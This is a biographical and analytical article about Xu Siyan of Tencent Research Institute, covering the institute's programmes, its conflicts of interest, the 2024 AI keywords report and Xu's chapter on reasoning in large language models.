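# Xu Siyan (徐思彦) at Tencent Research Institute: career and published work

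## Tencent Research Institute and Xu Siyan's career there

Xu Siyan (徐思彦) is a researcher associated with Tencent Research Institute (腾讯研究院), the part of the Chinese technology company Tencent that studies policy, industry and the social effects of technology. The institute's review of AI in 2024 lists Xu in its research team, and a July 2024 report on large AI models credits Xu on one chapter. Little other public information about Xu is available. Far more is available about the institute, and it helps in judging what a credit there means.

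Tencent connects more than a billion people through its messaging and social services. It also publishes games, runs a payment platform and sells advertising and cloud computing, according to its 2024 social value report, *腾讯可持续社会价值报告2024*. Tencent Research Institute studies the laws, markets and habits that surround such businesses. The institute's author biography on *Caict*, a page on the bookseller Porchlight Books' site, describes it as "a public strategy research unit of Tencent" and lists the company's products and data among the institute's advantages.

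The institute's website sorts its research into law and policy, digital society, and industrial economy. The site menu on Tencent Research Institute's *人机共生新框架* (2024), which announces a report on AI and sustainable development, also lists four special projects. Two of them, Tech for Good (科技向善) and AI&Society, cover how technology affects people's lives, and the other two cover new applications of digital technology and the future of cities. Some of the legal work is practical. Peng's *9月1日起施行!三部信用监管新规,有这 3 大亮点* (2021) explains three new sets of rules from China's market regulator, including the 29 situations in which a business can be put on an official list of serious offenders.

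Si Xiao, whose English name is Jason Si, heads the institute and is a vice president of Tencent. He has a doctorate in law and oversees the company's industry analysis and its policy research on the digital economy, platform governance and frontier technology, according to *Jason 个人信息* (2026), a profile from the law faculty of the Chinese University of Hong Kong. He is also editor-in-chief of the journal *Internet Frontiers* and supervises students at Peking University and Tsinghua University.

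Si started Tech for Good, which the institute dates to 2017. Tencent Research Institute's *Tech for Good*, an English introduction to the programme, says the institute aims to help new technology benefit most people and to build social responsibility into products and services so that the technology is not easily misused. The programme includes an annual forum, surveys, studies of user behaviour and an award called WeInnovate. The introduction opens with a remark by Tony Zhang, a co-founder of Tencent, that Tech for Good "is product ability". On that view, doing good is part of designing a product well, and a company cannot leave it to a charity budget. The whole company later adopted the slogan. Tencent's report for 2024 gives its mission and vision as 用户为本，科技向善, roughly "users first, technology for good".

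AI&Society is the institute's programme of seminars, interviews and research on the social effects of AI. Si described part of it in the preface to the institute's review of AI in 2024. The programme included seminars for specialists and a series called "a hundred people, a hundred questions". The institute's staff also published a daily digest of ten AI developments, a weekly list of 50 keywords and short explanatory videos, and by the end of the year they had a database of more than 300,000 Chinese characters on the progress of AI.

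The programme was still active in 2026. On 26 May, the institute and the law faculty of the University of Hong Kong held a forum on living with AI for more than 300 guests, according to HKU Faculty of Law's *AI&S (AI & Society) Forum 2026* (2026). Si spoke about individual experience and organisational change, and the legal scholar Christopher Yoo spoke about employment. The organisers released a research report on how AI changes organisations, and the last session covered AI in medicine.

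### Research inside an interested company

The institute's researchers work for a company with a stake in many of the law and policy questions they study. A rule on platforms, payments, personal data or AI models can raise Tencent's costs, close off a line of business, or hurt a competitor more than it hurts Tencent.

The institute's leaders have also worked directly on Tencent's public policy. Guo Kaitian, a senior Tencent executive, led the formation of the institute and became its chairman. He took charge of Tencent's public policy, legal affairs, marketing and public relations in September 2007, according to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's profile *Mr. Kaitian GUO (Leon Guo)*. The speaker biography in Stanford Law School's *Digital Economy Best Practices Conference 2019* lists Si as both dean of the institute and Director of Public Policy. He was thus responsible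 for research on internet regulation and for public policy at a company subject to that regulation.

The commercial side is easy to see in Tencent Research Institute's *2024大模型十大趋势* ("Ten Trends in Large Models"), published in July 2024. Four of its five co-publishers belong to Tencent: the institute itself, the Youtu research laboratory, the AI arm of Tencent Cloud, and Tencent Qingteng, which runs courses for business leaders. The fifth is Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The chapter on computing power includes the claim that Tencent's Angel platform trains large models 2.6 times as fast as mainstream frameworks. The chapter on creative work ranks Tencent's Hunyuan image generator among the best open-source models then available. Xu wrote neither chapter. Both comparisons may well be right, but they come from the supplier, so a careful reader would want an independent test before relying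 on them. The Hong Kong forum had a milder version of this problem, since one of the three products or companies in its case studies was Tencent's WorkBuddy.

People inside a company, however, can see how its products work and how customers use them, which outsiders often cannot, and the institute presents this access as a strength. Some of its staff also publish in academic journals, where editors and reviewers outside Tencent decide what to accept. These advantages help with a study of how older people use a messaging app, for example, but they help much less with the question of how strictly a government should regulate the company that owns the app. The evidence about the institute's management does not show that anyone altered a finding to suit Tencent, and it has no direct bearing on the quality of Xu's work.

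### Xu's career

Searches for 徐思彦 with the institute's name, and for "Xu Siyan" and "Siyan Xu", found no source for Xu's education, year of joining, job titles, stated research areas or current role. A staff page or media profile may exist, since searches by personal name miss many pages.

The remaining credits are from 2024. The institute itself published the review of AI in that year, which was in circulation by 7 January 2025, so Xu's place on the review's research team is good evidence that Xu worked with the institute on it. The report on large models is weaker evidence, because its credits page mixes people from the university with people from several parts of Tencent and gives employers only for the senior figures at the top. That page alone doesn't show which of the co-publishers Xu worked for. Neither credit shows when Xu joined the institute, since someone who first appears in a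 report in 2024 may already have been there for many years.

In English letters, "Xu" can stand for 徐 or 许, which are different surnames, and "Siyan" can stand for many given names that are distinct in Chinese. A thesis or conference paper by a "Siyan Xu" is therefore evidence about this Xu only if it gives the institute as the author's affiliation. Searching for the Chinese characters narrows the field, but other people are also named 徐思彦, so a university record in Chinese must also connect the person to the institute before it can fill the gap in the record of Xu's education.

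Xu's signed chapter is about reasoning in large language models. It establishes one subject that Xu has written about, but not a declared field of research. The institute's programmes touch on technology ethics, the study of what those who build and use technology owe to the people it affects, and responsible AI, the practice of building and running AI systems so that they are fair, safe, explainable and accountable. Cao Jianfeng, for years a research fellow there, works on technology ethics and AI governance. Technology ethics and responsible AI are both plausible fields for Xu, but the institute's programmes and Cao's work do not establish that Xu specialises in either.

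An author note, the line beside an article that gives the writer's title and employer at the time, could settle at least one of Xu's job titles. The institute has used such notes, including one that identifies Peng as a senior research fellow in an article on the market regulator's rules, published under the institute's name on 16 August 2021. The note is solid evidence of Peng's rank that month, but it doesn't show when Peng reached the rank or how long Peng kept it. A series of notes over several years could narrow down the date of a promotion or departure. Xu's byline in the 2024 report on large models gives only a name, with no title or employer.

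Profiles look more informative than author notes but can mislead more badly, because many are undated. According to Berggruen Institute's *Jianfeng Cao*, Cao was a research fellow at Tencent Research Institute from 2015 to 2026 and is now an associate professor at Shenzhen University Law School. World Economic Forum's *Jeff Jianfeng Cao*, an undated profile, still lists him as a senior research fellow at the institute. The page has a 2026 copyright line, but this doesn't show that he held the post that year, because a website can update that line on every page without anyone checking the biographies.

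The Berggruen profile is also undated, but it gives an end date for Cao's earlier job, so the writer must have finished or revised it in 2026 or later, after that job ended. *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan University report from July 2026, supports the profile by listing Cao under Shenzhen University. A biographer who had only the World Economic Forum's page would have left Cao in a post he no longer held. The same could happen with Xu if someone found an undated page with a job title, and only a recent, dated source could confirm that Xu still held the job.

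Job titles also need to be read with care. The two profiles of Cao differ over "senior", perhaps because the later one sums up eleven years in a single phrase and leaves out a promotion. Si is "dean" of the institute in CUHK Law's English text and "director" in HKU Faculty of Law's account, both from 2026, but both words translate the same Chinese title, 院长. If English sources for Xu's job do appear, different wording would not by itself mean that Xu had changed posts.

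The Hong Kong law faculty's account of the May 2026 forum does not mention Xu. But it names only the two keynote speakers from an event with at least seven sessions, so the omission is not evidence that Xu had left the institute.

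## The 2024 AI keywords report and other work credited to Xu Siyan

The 2024 AI keywords report is Tencent Research Institute's (腾讯研究院) review of that year. Its credits list Li Ruilong, Cao Shiyi (曹士圯), Yuan Xiaohui and Xu Siyan as the research team. Li and Yuan also planned the project. Si Xiao, Feng Hongsheng and Liu Qiong advised, and Li Jigang and a writer who goes by 数字生命卡兹克 are credited with joint research.

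The report's official title and publication date are uncertain. The copy in circulation is a repost from a document-sharing site, and the institute's own page for it has not been found. The appendix is headed "AI50关键词附录", or "appendix to the 50 AI keywords", so "keywords report" is a fair description.

Li, Yuan and Xu had already each signed a chapter in Tencent Research Institute's July 2024 report on large models, which also credits Si and Liu Qiong. Li and Yuan are therefore Xu's best-documented collaborators, with two shared projects in about six months. However, shared credits don't show whether people wrote anything together or who did most of the work.

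### How the team made the cards

The 50 keywords fall into eight fields: image processing, video generation, 3D generation, programming assistants, agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks), AI that runs on phones and other devices, robots, and foundation models. The team chose them from the institute's database on the year's progress in AI and made a card for each.

Every card has a "fast thinking" part and a "slow thinking" part. According to Si's preface, researchers wrote the prompts and made the value judgements for the fast thinking part, while AI produced a definition, a picture and a closing motto. The slow thinking part has a few lettered observations, a chain of reasoning in logical symbols, and some closing insights. The team drew on its own roundtables and special studies for this part, and AI helped work out the reasoning, insights and judgements about trends.

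AI was used in both parts, so a given phrase may come from Xu, a colleague, or a language model whose draft nobody changed much. No card has a named writer, and none of the report's views can be attributed to Xu alone.

The subjects of the cards in the keywords report don't reliably show which credited author wrote them. Several cards do match chapters in the July report. Xu wrote the chapter on reasoning, and there is a card on "slow thinking" in AI models. Li wrote about AI on devices and favoured combining local models with stronger ones in the cloud, which is also the message of one card. Yuan wrote about open-source models, and there is a card on those too. But Wang Shu, who wrote the July chapter on video games as a training ground for agents, is not credited in the keywords report, even though it has a card recommending games for training robots. Either someone else wrote that card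 or Wang helped without credit.

### The social simulation card

Social simulation (社会模拟) means building a virtual population and watching what group behaviour emerges from the way its members interact. The card has four observations:

- A. The systems consist of generative agents, a memory stream and a reflection module.
- B. Agents are moving from general-purpose to personalised.
- C. Developers need to consider accuracy, bias and ethics.
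- D. "Agent banks" are becoming a new tool for social science.

A generative agent is a simulated person whose words and actions come from a language model. Its memory stream records what happens to it, and its reflection module turns those memories into more general conclusions that can guide its later behaviour. The card does not define "agent bank", which presumably means a collection of simulated people that researchers can survey and experiment on.

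The team paired three concerns with remedies: accuracy with better simulation of behaviour, bias with fairness mechanisms, and privacy with an ethical framework. The concerns are sensible. If simulated poor farmers are caricatures, for example, a researcher who polls simulated voters will get a precise but wrong answer. And since the team expected real data to shape the agents, the people described by that data have an interest in how researchers use their simulated counterparts. The card's conclusion is that the field is moving from "technical feasibility" to "social suitability" and faces technical and ethical challenges.

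The reasoning may not support that conclusion. Arrows link the observations, from A to B to C to D. A key at the back of the report defines the arrow as a sufficient condition, "if p holds, then q holds", and lists some laws of inference.

The argument fails on that definition. The arrow from A to B would mean that if the systems have those three components, agents are becoming more personalised. But a developer could build a system with all three components and fill it with generic agents. The key also includes the law of contraposition, which turns "if p then q" into "if not q then not p". By that law, the arrow would also imply that if agents stopped becoming more personalised, the systems would not have the three components, which is absurd.

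The step from C to D is worse, because concern about accuracy and bias is no reason to think social scientists are adopting agent banks, and might well be a reason for them to wait.

Presumably nobody on the team meant any of this. Elsewhere on the card, an arrow joins "general model" to "personalised agent". Neither phrase can be true or false, and the arrow just means "gives way to". A double arrow links "bias problem" and "fairness mechanism". The key defines this symbol as derivation, but here it means "calls for".

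Other cards use logical notation just as loosely. Many have formulas like ∀(scaling up) → ∃(data limits ∧ diminishing returns), where ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists") have no variable to range over. Several use ∨ ("or"), which is missing from the key.

The symbols therefore abbreviate claims without proving anything. This does little harm in summary cards, except that it makes them look more rigorous than they are. The conclusion needs evidence, such as a comparison between the answers of simulated people and those of the real people they represent, and the card gives none.

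### The Scaling Law card

Scaling laws describe how a model's errors fall as developers increase its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. The keywords team expected diminishing returns from making models bigger in pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns to predict text. They drew on Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who compared data to fossil fuel. The internet holds a limited amount of text, and computing power grows faster than the supply of data. The team looked for new growth in more autonomous agents, synthetic data (data that rules or models generate), more computation when a model answers, and methods inspired by biology.

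This argument is better than the one about social simulation because it includes a mechanism. But the card lists "Pretraining will meet a bottleneck" first among its observations, although that is the forecast the others ought to support. And knowing that the stock of text is finite isn't enough to predict when the limit will constrain training, or how much more a better method could extract from the same text.

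In the same weeks, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2024), a government research institute, was more optimistic, writing in its December 2024 *人工智能发展报告* that scaling laws were still effective. The two views are compatible because the academy was describing the previous year, while the keywords team was looking ahead.

Parts of the keywords report are more optimistic about scale. According to the card on image generation, scaling laws are only beginning to work for images, with models growing from 800 million to 12 billion parameters. The card on video describes training at scale as the general way to solve hard generation tasks. Synthetic data, one of the proposed remedies, are easy to make but hard to make well, according to the card on that subject, and they tend to become less realistic as they become more structured.

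### Xu's chapter on reasoning

Only one piece of writing signed by Xu alone has turned up, and no interviews or talks. It is the second chapter of Tencent Research Institute's July 2024 report, and it discusses in three pages what reasoning in large language models will mean for businesses and individuals. Xu argues that reasoning sets these models apart from earlier AI, and that companies will sell it through the cloud as "intelligence as a service" (智力即服务).

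Software companies usually charge for subscriptions per user account, which ties the price to the cost of employees, and they promise that those employees will get more done. Xu advises start-ups to sell the finished work instead. A company that wants better marketing could break that goal into tasks, such as analysing market trends and predicting what consumers will do, and buy each one as a service. It could avoid a large upfront investment and buy more or less as its needs changed. Xu thinks intelligence may eventually become a public utility, like electricity.

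Xu is just as hopeful about individuals. Xu doesn't see AI simply as a replacement for human ability, and expects "super producers" to emerge who work well with AI, think across disciplines, have a personal brand and a wide network, are driven to innovate, and are aware of technology ethics. The chapter doesn't mention technology ethics anywhere else, and Xu doesn't explain what this awareness would require.

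The evidence is thin, with no test results, prices or customers. Xu describes chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps, and cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's idea of "Software 2.0", in which trained models take over from conventional programming. Xu also includes a diagram from a survey of research on reasoning.

In explaining reasoning, Xu also confuses two meanings of the Chinese word 推理, which can mean either reasoning or inference. Inference is running a trained model on new data. Xu defines 推理 as logical derivation and problem-solving, but then explains it partly by describing inference. Spam filters perform inference too, so inference can't be what makes language models good at reasoning.

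The team that included Xu had a more specific account by the time of the keywords report. In its "slow thinking" card, 腾讯研究院 credits reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and longer computation before each answer. Xu's chapter does not mention reinforcement learning. The card may reflect a change in Xu's view or only a colleague's view.

Two other chapters of the July report give reasons to doubt Xu's chapter, though no published objection to it has turned up. Xu names law, medical advice and scientific research as promising fields, and writes that the service model protects users' data and privacy. Yuan, however, expected that medicine, research, law and finance would be more likely to choose open-source models, because these fields have strict privacy and security requirements. Xu also writes that continual updates guarantee the service's reliability, but Cao Jianfeng,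 in the chapter on keeping AI in line with human values, lists hallucination, in which AI confidently states falsehoods, among the risks of handing decisions to machines.

Hallucination is also a problem for the comparison with electricity. A unit of electricity is the same whoever supplies it, but someone who buys a legal analysis has to check that it is correct, and may need a lawyer for that.

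Si's preface to the July report has several sentences about reasoning that are almost identical to sentences in Xu's chapter, and it uses the same name for the cloud service. Both texts even have the same misprint, 所未有 for 前所未有 ("unprecedented"). Someone must have copied one text from the other, or both from a shared draft. Xu signed the chapter, so it is fair to treat its argument as Xu's stated view, but we can't tell whether Xu or Si first wrote those sentences.

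刘 and 孙 (2025), writing in the science journal 科技导报, used the July report's phrase "machine external brain" and listed the topics of its first four chapters in order, including Xu's. That passage does not discuss Xu's argument about selling finished work, so it is evidence that the report was read, but not that 刘 and 孙 agreed with Xu.

### Publications on explainable AI and Tech for Good

The available material on two other bodies of work at the institute does not name Xu. One is a report on explainable AI, which aims to make algorithms' decisions understandable to people. The announcement, 腾讯研究院's *腾讯发布国内首份可解释 AI 报告* (21 January 2022), describes the report as the first of its kind in China but lists no authors.

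Six weeks later the institute helped run an online forum on trustworthy AI, and the technology news site 机器之心 (2022) published the programme. Wang Huanchao, a researcher at the institute, presented Tencent's work with Wu Bingzhe of Tencent AI Lab. Cao Jianfeng chaired a discussion of explainability, its legal requirements and its relation to fairness. This suggests that Wang and Cao represented the institute publicly on the subject, but Xu may still have contributed to the report. The report's credit list would be the place to check.

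The other is Tech for Good. Tencent Research Institute's programme page carries an essay on innovation by Zhou Zhenghua, from the journal *Internet Frontiers*, and another version of the page promotes reports on AI in finance and advertising without naming their authors. Neither version mentions Xu.
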